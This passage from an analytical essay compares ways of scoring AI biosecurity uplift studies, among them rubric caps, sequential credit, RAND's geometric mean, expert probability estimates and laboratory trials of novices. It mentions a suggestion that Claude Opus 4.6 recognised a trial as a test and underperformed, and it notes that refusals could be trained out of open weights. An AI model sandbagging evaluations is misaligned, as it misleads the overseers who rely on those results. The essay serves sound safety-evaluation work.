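| Cap | The same, but a plan with a fatal error can't score above 30 | 30 out of 100 |
| Sequential credit | Points stop at the first broken step | 70 out of 100 |
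| 80/20 mixture | 80% from the additive score and 20% from sequential credit | 86 out of 100 |
| Product | Each step scores 0 or 1, and the scores multiply | 0 |
| Geometric mean | Each step gets a rating from 1 to 9; the result is the tenth root of their product | 7.2 out of 9 |
| Expert's estimate | An expert states the chance that the radio will play | 0% if the builder follows the text exactly, perhaps 90% if the builder looks for faults |

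### Caps and credit for unbroken progress

A cap limits a plan's score once the grader finds a fatal error. The designer has to set the cap below the lowest score a working plan could get. If the only gates are the diode, amplifier, battery and loudspeaker connection, the worst radio that still plays scores 40, so a cap of 30 keeps every silent radio below every working one.

The cap gives the same score to every failing plan with enough points to reach it. A silent radio with nine correct steps scores the same as one with three. Improving the aerial in the better plan doesn't raise its score, but connecting the loudspeaker raises it from 30 to 100. Averages also remain ambiguous. An arm with a mean of 30 could consist entirely of capped plans, or 30% of its plans could be perfect and the rest could score zero.

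Under sequential credit, the number of points lost to an error depends on where it comes. The silent radio gets 70 points because seven correct steps precede the mistake, but it would get 10 if the connection were the second step. This suits a task in which nobody can start a step before finishing the previous one. It also means that help with early steps raises the score more than help with later ones. Suppose writers have a 70% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others. If a model raises the first step to 100%, the average sequential score rises by 9.7 points. The same improvement on the last step adds only 0.1, because few plans get that far without a mistake. An additive rubric would give three points for either improvement, and the share of working plans would rise from 2.8% to 4.0% in both cases.

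Walsh (2024) criticises this feature of OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. He points out that someone who made an early mistake but got everything afterwards right would score much like someone who had found no correct information. He suggests that researchers look for patterns in which steps people missed and why. OpenAI's rule applied only within each category of steps, which limited this problem.

Mixing additive and sequential credit reduces the penalty. The 80/20 mixture gives the silent radio 72 points for its nine correct steps and 14 for its unbroken run of seven. The total of 86 is close to the plain additive score of 90 because sequential credit counts for only a fifth of the marks. A small 2026 trial of a new AI model used a mixture of this kind for its scores.

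### The Beam trial

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Before the release, the company wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from existing open-weight models, so it compared Beam with one of them, Kimi K3, and had no group that used only the internet.

An outside provider recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with each model's identity hidden behind an alias. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus and could use only their assigned model.

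Nemesys Insights, the firm that also worked on Amazon's study, built the rubric with two outside experts. It had 14 pass/fail indicators, weighted by their importance to success, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the sequence of stages. A client more interested in unbroken progress could have raised that 20% share. One expert graded all the plans.

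The Beam trial's designers deliberately left several key indicators out of the rubric, because a complete one could have helped someone with the project. Anthropic handled the same hazard by grading against its gates and keeping the list private. Omitting items from the grading has a bigger drawback, because a plan can lack something essential and still get full marks, as a silent radio would if the rubric left out the loudspeaker connection. So a perfect score in the Beam trial would not have proved that a plan could work.

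Nobody came close to one.

| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 8 | 9 |
| Highest score | 56 | about 4 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Judging by the group means, the only other scores above zero were about 10 with Kimi K3 and about 4 with Beam. Passing any indicator should have earned points, so the 17 people who scored zero presumably passed none of the 14 indicators. Partial credit is meant to keep scores from clustering at the bottom of the scale, but it can't when every item is too hard for nearly everyone.

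Reflection AI sees evidence of a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam but acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. The evidence is very thin. If those three scores had been distributed at random between two groups of ten, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 47% of the time. Without the person who scored 56, the Kimi K3 group would have averaged about 1.1.

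Even a real gap might not reflect a difference in the models' knowledge. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam gave the expected refusal 64.6% of the time, and Kimi K3 at most 35.9% of the time. Low scores with Beam could therefore come partly from refusals, which someone with access to the weights could try to train away. Beam certainly had relevant knowledge. It scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 models, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert on that test.

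The company concludes more broadly that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Even without an internet-only group, the scores support this. They can't fall below zero, so a control group could have averaged at most 0.4 points below the Beam group and 6.6 points below the Kimi K3 group. The average uplift from Beam was therefore tiny at most in this sample and on this rubric.

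But the average of 6.6 includes one novice who reached 56 in five hours. That person may have been unusually capable and would have done as well with a search engine, or Kimi K3 may have made the difference. Only a control group could help distinguish these explanations. At 95% confidence, one high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and Beam's zero among ten is compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that most novices made no measurable progress in five hours with either model. It can't rule out substantial help for a minority, and Reflection AI treated the result as one piece of evidence among several.

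### RAND's geometric mean

Multiplying item scores penalises a weak item without reducing every plan to pass or fail. If each item scores 0 or 1, the product is the same as strict gating. With intermediate scores, a low score on one item lowers the whole result, and high scores on other items can only partly make up for it. Taking a root of the product returns it to the original scale.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early RAND study, used this method. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

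Four biology experts rated each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts did the same for its operational feasibility. A 1 meant that catastrophic flaws made the plan unworkable, and a 9 that it had no flaws. The experts first graded separately, then met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest ratings before settling on their final ones. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two results:

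viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with scores of 4 and 9 gets 6, slightly less than the ordinary average of 6.5. Mouton and colleagues chose this rule because an attack needs both elements, and because a team might write an excellent operational plan around biology that couldn't work.

One team's operational score of 4.50 was well above the 3.00 of the internet-only team in the same scenario, but its biological score of 1.25 was the lowest in the study. The experts found the biology sparse and partly wrong, and the team had based its operations on those mistaken assumptions. The plan's overall score was 2.37 because the study used the geometric mean of the two scores, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

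The choice made almost no difference to the study's overall result. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Ordinary averages of the published ratings also give 0.22, because most plans had similar scores for biology and operations.

The geometric mean also penalizes a critical failure much less than a gate does, for two reasons. First, the scale starts at 1, so the product can never be zero. A plan with unworkable biology and flawless operations would score √(1 × 9) = 3, which on RAND's scale means it needs substantial revision. Second, taking a root dilutes one bad rating among many good ones. With ten steps, nine rated 9 and the loudspeaker connection rated 1, the silent radio scores 7.2, which is in the range RAND called satisfactory.

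None of RAND's plans reached that range. The best score, 5.24, came from an extra team skilled at getting around models' safeguards. The team finished late, so only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model.

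The study tested models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It could detect only differences of about one point or more, and Mouton and colleagues estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. Walsh adds that plans with the same low score may fail for very different reasons, and that systematically comparing their contents could reveal this. Mouton and colleagues came to a similar view and proposed dividing biology and operations into narrower criteria in future studies.

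### Asking experts whether the whole plan would succeed

In Amazon's study, experts estimated the chance of success directly as a percentage, whereas the numbers on RAND's scale don't correspond to any particular chance. Gupta and colleagues describe a form on which technical experts rated the accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success of each element of a plan, such as production or acquiring resources. Security experts, called "operational experts" in the study, rated the chances of getting through each element and of being stopped by the authorities. Both groups then estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, cause mass casualties.

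The graders had to rate each element as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This instruction matters because it turns the element ratings into conditional probabilities, which multiply correctly whether or not the steps are independent:

P(all succeed) = P(first) × P(second, if the first succeeded) × …

An expert who gives each of five elements a 60% chance should therefore give all five together about an 8% chance. Anyone with both sets of ratings could check whether the experts' overall estimates are consistent with their estimates for the elements.

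A direct estimate lets an expert consider things no rubric lists, such as whether a plan as a whole is too complicated for one person. It also requires the expert to assume more about what the writer knew. Amazon's guidelines reminded graders that participants had worked under time pressure, and told them not to penalise bullet points if the writer could probably have supplied the details, but to lower the rating if a crucial step was missing. On a radio plan, one grader might assume that the writer knew to connect the loudspeaker, while another might treat the connection as a missing step. The guidelines didn't ask graders to identify the errors they found, so readers can't tell from the ratings alone which assumption a grader made.

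| Domain | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts | Threshold for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 14% | 17% |

The first column of percentages is the share of cases in which experts judged that the model taught at least as well as an experienced specialist with a doctorate. The next two are average estimates of how likely the plans people wrote with its help were to work. (In the nuclear scenario, "delivery" means obtaining material and smuggling it.) The two measures are only loosely connected. A model can explain chemistry very well to someone whose plan still fails because of money, equipment or one bad decision. The model taught almost equally well in the chemical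 and radiological domains, but the technical experts thought the radiological plans were about twice as likely to succeed.

Neither measure is uplift, since both describe only plans written or revised with the model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

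The estimates also depended on who made them. On average, technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. Perhaps the operational experts, who were trained in security, couldn't see the biological errors. When the groups differed, Gupta and colleagues used the lower average, which here was 2.6%, below the study's threshold of 4%. The midpoint would have been about 11%, above the threshold.

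A note under the main results table probably misstates the threshold for judging whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. It gives 70%, which no domain came near, yet the table marks the radiological plans as exceeding the threshold at 23%. An appendix gives a separate threshold for each domain, and these agree with the marks in the table. The 70% figure belongs to a different criterion, the share of cases in which the model gave interactive technical instruction. The group sizes in the same table also add up to 531, four more than the stated total.

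The thresholds in the appendix come from historical cases. For example, attackers used their weapon in three of 42 known radiological plots and 214 of 387 chemical plots, so the thresholds are 7% and 55% respectively. The radiological plans passed partly because past attempts had rarely succeeded. A 23% chance of success would have fallen far short of the chemical threshold.

### When one improved rating is enough

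In its main test for uplift, Amazon considered each average rating separately, without using those thresholds or combining the ratings into a score. It could find material uplift if any one average rating showed a significant gain of at least 10% of the range, for both new and revised plans.

This reverses the logic of strict gating. For a plan with five graded elements, the experts' forms produce 29 average ratings, and a large enough gain in any one of them satisfies the rule. The rule can therefore catch a large improvement on a single step, which a total score would dilute. If a model raised the accuracy rating of one radio step by two points out of ten and changed nothing else, the average over ten steps would rise by only 0.2.

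However, an improved step can trigger the rule even if that step wasn't the one holding people back. For example, better instructions for the box could trigger it even if none of the radios worked. That may be acceptable for an early warning, since the researchers can then examine the step that improved.

Other parts of the design made false alarms less likely. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of ratings they tested and required gains in both comparisons. In the chemical domain, the model improved operational ratings only when people revised an existing plan. In at least one domain, new plans and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions. A study with only one comparison could have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

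The researchers also set a stricter standard for their overall verdict, which required the model to exceed all the capability criteria at once, including those for expert-level instruction and reliability. The model did so only in the radiological domain. The final decision therefore had its own gates, although a gain on any single rating could satisfy the first.

### Simulating a plan step by step

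Expert estimates are slow and expensive. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a method that needs no human grader. Software splits instructions written by an AI model into steps and estimates each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar items in a collection of past results. It then simulates the plan many times, with each step succeeding or failing at random according to its estimated chance, and records how often all the steps succeed.

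The simulation assumes that the steps are independent, so its average approaches the product of the step probabilities, the formula used earlier for ten-step radios. The result can be no more accurate than those probabilities, and errors in them accumulate. If the software overestimates every step by 10%, its estimate for a ten-step plan is about 2.6 times too high. Kim and Potluri calculate that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the final result by only about 1%, but their calculation concerns deviations around a correct average, where high and low values largely cancel.

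The result also depends on how finely the software divides the plan. If "connect the loudspeaker" counts as one step with a 90% chance of success, it multiplies the total by 0.9. If the software splits it into "strip the wire" and "solder the wire", each with a 90% chance, the two steps multiply the total by 0.81. This method can therefore penalise a writer for adding detail that an additive rubric might reward.

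As a test, Kim and Potluri had a small open-weight model with weakened safeguards write instructions for several weapons, and asked two experts with doctorates to estimate the chance of success. For one weapon, the software's estimate was 0.82% and the experts' was 0.5%. For another, the software's was 1.18% and the experts' was 16.5%, about 14 times as high. The researchers describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but this second gap was more than an order of magnitude. It isn't clear which estimate was closer to the truth, since nobody could carry out the instructions to check.

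The software might be too pessimistic because it assumes that a person follows one answer from the model without checking facts, asking follow-up questions or choosing the best of several answers. It could also be too optimistic because it treats correct information as enough for success and leaves out the difficulty of the physical work.

MOCET calculates its final score by multiplying the chance of success by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same weapon. With the software's estimates, the first weapon scores 18.94 expected casualties per attempt and the second scores 0.58, a difference of about 33 times. The experts' estimates would give scores of about 11.6 and 8.2, so the two weapons would look almost equally dangerous.

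## Laboratory trials: progress on steps and completion of the whole

In a laboratory trial, participants carry out harmless tasks and instruments measure the results, so nobody has to judge whether a written plan would work. These trials can show whether people who do better on individual steps also complete the whole task more often.

### The 2025 trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without their safety classifiers.

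Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who fails any one of these tasks can't construct a virus. The main outcome was thus a form of strict gating with three gates. The staff who measured the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

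| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **0.79** |

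People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but one fewer of them completed the core sequence. None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and AI users succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). The researchers didn't correct for multiple tests because they regarded each task as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

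### Progress through the steps

The researchers also set a milestone partway through each task. More AI users reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). In virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. The researchers then divided these four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead on all but the final step of cloning. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

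A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An early lead therefore tends to persist in later steps, and the same people count several times. Some early steps also require very little. The first step of every task is the participant's own report of having started, and three tasks give credit for requesting materials, even the wrong ones.

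Milestones can also be misleading. Among participants with AI, 14 succeeded at virus production but only ten reached its milestone, because the two measured different things. Researchers must also judge where to set a gate, even when the result is physically measured. After the trial, but before learning which participants had used AI, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied too little DNA for the higher target to be realistic.

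One of the 22 steps gave far too much credit, because many AI users requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then worked with the wrong ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found this by checking which materials people had used. The original analysis recorded only what they had requested: 60 of the 77 AI users requested materials for cloning, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Since only 12 succeeded, most of the failures had appeared to happen at the bench.

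In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and four others used the right pieces with the wrong method. The 12 successes are 41% of the 29 people who could have succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of success at the hands-on stage, because people who chose wrongly might also have been clumsier in the laboratory. The original step had the same weakness as a rubric that gives credit for correct statements regardless of the errors around them.

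### Why the gains didn't add up

If success at the three core tasks were independent, the share of people completing all of them would be the product of the three success rates:

Internet only: 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 ≈ 1.2%

With AI: 0.688 × 0.156 × 0.182 ≈ 2.0%

The formula predicts about one completion in the internet arm and one or two in the AI arm, but there were five in the internet arm and four in the AI arm. It also predicts that AI users would finish about 1.6 times as often as participants in the internet arm, but they finished slightly less often.

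Part of the discrepancy comes from the trial's rules. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so these two tasks could not be independent, and anyone who produced the virus needed only to succeed at cloning to complete the sequence. The count also includes 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, none of whom succeeded at cloning. Including them makes success look more concentrated in the same people.

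Among the 128 regular attenders, 12 people in the AI arm succeeded at cloning and 13 at virus production, compared with 14 and nine in the internet arm. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, between four and five people would be expected to complete both (about 2.4 with AI and 2.0 without), but nine did. That many would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so people who succeeded at one task were probably more likely to succeed at the other. Differences in general ability may be one reason, since people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

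The trial's pilot simulations gave internet users success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the core tasks, which multiply to 13%. Its designers predicted a higher completion rate, 18.8%, because they assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production.

The overlap also explains how the AI arm could do better on single tasks but not on the whole sequence. Fourteen people produced the virus in the AI arm, compared with nine in the internet arm. But only four of the 14 had also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are too small to show that AI weakened the link between the tasks, but the extra successes in virus production were mostly among people who failed at cloning.

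Even the nine people who completed the sequence had not carried out one continuous project. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants could attempt that step without having cloned anything. In a real project, someone who failed at cloning would have had nothing to use in the next stage. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### No help, or a small effect that the trial couldn't detect

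On one reading, AI didn't help where it mattered. AI users finished no more often than people without AI, and someone who gets further through a dangerous project but never finishes has not made a weapon. The designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A true rate near 40% would almost never produce only four completions among 77 people.

The result also surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

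Participants' experiences fit this reading. AI users lost confidence in the models' usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

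The other reading is that AI helped a little, but too few people finished for the trial to detect it. With five completions in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 (17%) for a significant difference. The researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change which arm came out ahead.

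To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For completing the core sequence of three tasks, the estimate is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If the tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 on each would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9.

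The researchers did this analysis after they knew how few people had finished, and both intervals include no effect or harm from AI. Combining the tasks also brings in an assumption familiar from additive scoring, because many successes in pipetting and cell culture raise the estimate for a sequence of tasks in which AI users did slightly worse. That is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way across tasks, but it is less convincing for cloning, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

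The trial therefore gives good reason to reject a large effect for novices using these models, but it does little to distinguish no effect from a modest one. Most forecasters' views of the danger changed little. Before learning the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again, 26 had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them, and the median was 0.2%.

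### What held people back

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some commentators thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The reanalysis favours the second explanation for much of the failure at cloning, because choosing the pieces of DNA is a problem someone can solve at a computer. The cell culture results also favour that explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet arm succeeded.

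Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, gives a third explanation in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The results of a trial like this depend on participants' skill in using a model as well as on the model's abilities. 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. More practice or better tools might have produced a larger effect. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Righetti says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

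The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who would be more likely to notice a wrong answer and know what to ask next. A model that misleads a beginner about cloning might still save a biology graduate weeks of work.

### Two smaller pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that took about three days. Five people had only the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group passed all three daily checks. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group.

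A chemical test then detected the protein itself in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the AI group. Two of the seven people who had passed all three daily checks had therefore not made the product.

The difference between the groups was one person, and with five people in each, only a difference of at least four would have been statistically significant. Experts also gave advice to participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a study. The paper recommends dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This shows where people have trouble, including in later segments that those who failed early would never reach in a strict sequence.

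Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. When a task is that easy, a model has little room to improve the results. The Los Alamos researchers had a similar problem and advised choosing tasks that almost nobody could finish without AI. Active Site's core sequence met that requirement, but almost nobody finished it with AI either.

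### Why the 2025 result doesn't settle the matter for later models

The main trial used models now more than a year old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released several generations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered people's cloning attempts. The newer models also give better answers to badly worded questions. If better advice led more people to choose workable DNA and a workable method, more would probably succeed at cloning, but the reanalysis can't show how many of them would then complete the sequence.

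Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI models the records from 20 points in real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, which is often what a stuck beginner needs help with. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test involved no human participants, and its criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so a different but sensible choice could lose points.

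Righetti proposes running large laboratory trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went to fixed costs, and giving participants another model to use would be straightforward. A repeat would probably need more people or a longer study period. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If five people in the internet arm again completed it, the difference between the arms would not be statistically significant at either rate in a trial of the same size.

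## How to choose and report a rubric structure

Laboratory trials take months and can cost nearly $2 million, so developers will probably keep testing most new models with written plans. The designer of such a study has to choose a statistic, decide which items are gates, check that graders can apply them, and report enough for outsiders to interpret the result. Published guidance covers how to run these trials and what to disclose about grading, but the advice below on matching statistics to decisions, sorting items and testing a rubric with planted errors is inferred from the trials and arithmetic described so far, not taken from a published standard.

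### Start from the decision

| Decision | Most useful statistic | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of rising capability | Mean score and critical failures per plan, against a control arm | The working-plan share, which can stay at zero while people learn most of the steps |
| A claim that a model can't enable a working attack | The upper limit on the working-plan share, with the number of near misses | A middling mean score, or no working plans in a small trial |
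| A comparison of two models | Differences in score and in critical failures between randomly assigned arms | Ratios to separate control groups |

In an early-warning study, a false alarm leads only to a further study, so the rule for raising an alarm can be sensitive. Under Amazon's rule, for example, a gain of a tenth of the range on any one rating could be enough. Gupta and colleagues therefore distinguish a screening signal from a confirmed finding of risk.

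*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. With two arms of 25 people and no working plans in the control arm, the model arm would need eight working plans to reach significance at 0.005, compared with six at 0.05. The stricter level makes sense for a published claim that a model causes uplift, but an early-warning test that used it would miss many real increases.

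A trial can show that working plans are rarer than some figure, but it cannot prove that a model is unable to enable a working attack. The designer should therefore choose the figure first and then recruit enough people. If no plan works, 59 plans are enough to put the 95% upper limit on the true share of working plans at 5%, and 299 are enough to put it at 1%. Amazon's largest set of plans written or revised with the model had 94 plans, all for the biological scenario. Even if experts had judged all 94 unworkable, the true share could have been as high as 3%.

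A study with fewer participants can still provide reassurance if additive scores are low and even the best plan contains few of the necessary steps. A mean of 50 out of 100 alone rules out very little, since half the plans could be perfect and the other half blank. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most tests, because the maximum usually shows the most worrying answer. In one of their hypothetical examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a higher score means only that more testing is needed.

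To compare two models, researchers should randomly assign people from the same pool and give them the same time, rubric and graders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's protocol trials, the ratio of the model arm's score to the control arm's rose from 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The paper suggests that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed, but the time limits also changed from trial to trial.

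The ratio also makes the first change look small. Opus 4's average of 0.50 implies a control average of about 0.27, and the 0.67 first reported for Opus 4.5 implies about 0.34. The gap between the arms grew by nearly half, while the ratio rose by 8%.

Comparisons can also fail because of how a test is scored. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from an automated virology test. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required them to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The question sets differed slightly, but the easier format had probably reached its ceiling. A pilot can show whether plans' scores are likely to bunch at either end of the scale.

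### Sort the items with three questions

The designer first has to state what the plan should achieve, who will carry it out, and with what resources. In the radio example, suppose the goal is to play a chosen station through a loudspeaker, and the builder is a beginner with one set of parts and nobody to ask for help.

The designer then makes an item a gate only if the plan would fail without it, nothing else in the plan could do the same job, and this builder would not notice and repair the mistake. The other items only earn points. Gates can also earn points, so that the total score covers the whole plan.

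| Item | Fails without it? | Replaceable? | Would this builder repair it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, volume knob, earth wire | No | – | – | Points |
| Capacitor | Yes | Yes, by a sliding contact on the coil | – | Points |
| Aerial | Yes | No | Yes, a longer wire is the obvious thing to try | Points |
| Loudspeaker connection | Yes | No | Yes, the bare terminals are in plain sight | Points |
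| Battery included | Yes | No | Yes, nothing switches on | Points |
| Battery the right way round | Yes | No | No, the mistake may destroy the only amplifier | Gate |
| Coil, diode, amplifier | Yes | No | No, the radio fails without showing why | Gates |

The first question alone would give the seven gates listed earlier for a radio that can choose a station, but the other two questions reduce them to four. They also split the battery into two items, because a missing battery is easy to add but one connected backwards can do permanent damage. A plan still needs some way to tune, so the coil gate should require a circuit that can select a station, with or without a capacitor.

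The silent radio now passes every gate. It failed under the earlier rubrics because they measured whether the text would work as written, whereas the third question is whether this builder would end up with a working radio. If the builder had to seal the radio and post it untested, the loudspeaker connection would become a gate again. A study that needs both answers can have graders mark repairable fatal errors separately, then report the working-plan share with and without counting those errors as failures.

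Repairable errors are also worth counting because several together can be much harder to fix than one. A beginner can find a loose wire in a radio, but if the radio also has no aerial and a flat battery, no single repair will make it play, and the beginner may undo a correct repair because it seemed to fail. The designer could therefore fail any plan with, say, three or more repairable fatal errors.

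The answers to the third question depend on the actor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts lone actors, who remain limited by their expertise and practical skill, with organised groups, which can pool skills and infrastructure. A group would repair more mistakes, so a rubric for a group needs fewer gates than one for a lone novice. The review recommends reporting uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise.

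Experts can easily misjudge what a novice would notice, so evidence from real attempts is valuable. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 27 people with AI still used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last cloning attempts. An expert might well have expected them to find that mistake.

### Test the rubric on plans with known faults

Before the study, the designer should test whether graders can apply the gates. For the radio, the designer could start with three published designs that people have built successfully and make seven versions of each. One version has no flaws, four each contain one planted error at a different gate, one has a badly made box, and one leaves out the loudspeaker connection. Graders then assess all 21 versions without knowing which is which.

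Nine of the plans, including those with the bad box or the missing connection, should pass every gate. Each of the other 12 should fail only at its planted error. If graders reject a sound plan, the gate may be too strict, or the rubric may not allow for another valid route. If they miss a planted error, the rubric's wording may be too vague. Each copy needs its own wording, or graders could find the errors by comparing two versions of the same design.

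A test of this size can expose a badly worded gate, but it can't show that errors are rare. Even if graders caught all 12 planted errors, they might still miss up to 22% of such errors in the long run. If they passed all nine plans that should pass, they might still wrongly reject up to 28% of such plans.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes people make. Ho and Berg raise this problem with ProtocolQA, an automated test whose designers put artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked AI models to find them. Using mistakes from a pilot study would make the planted errors more realistic. Practitioners interviewed for the STREAM standard recommend piloting and revising a task before recruiting many participants.

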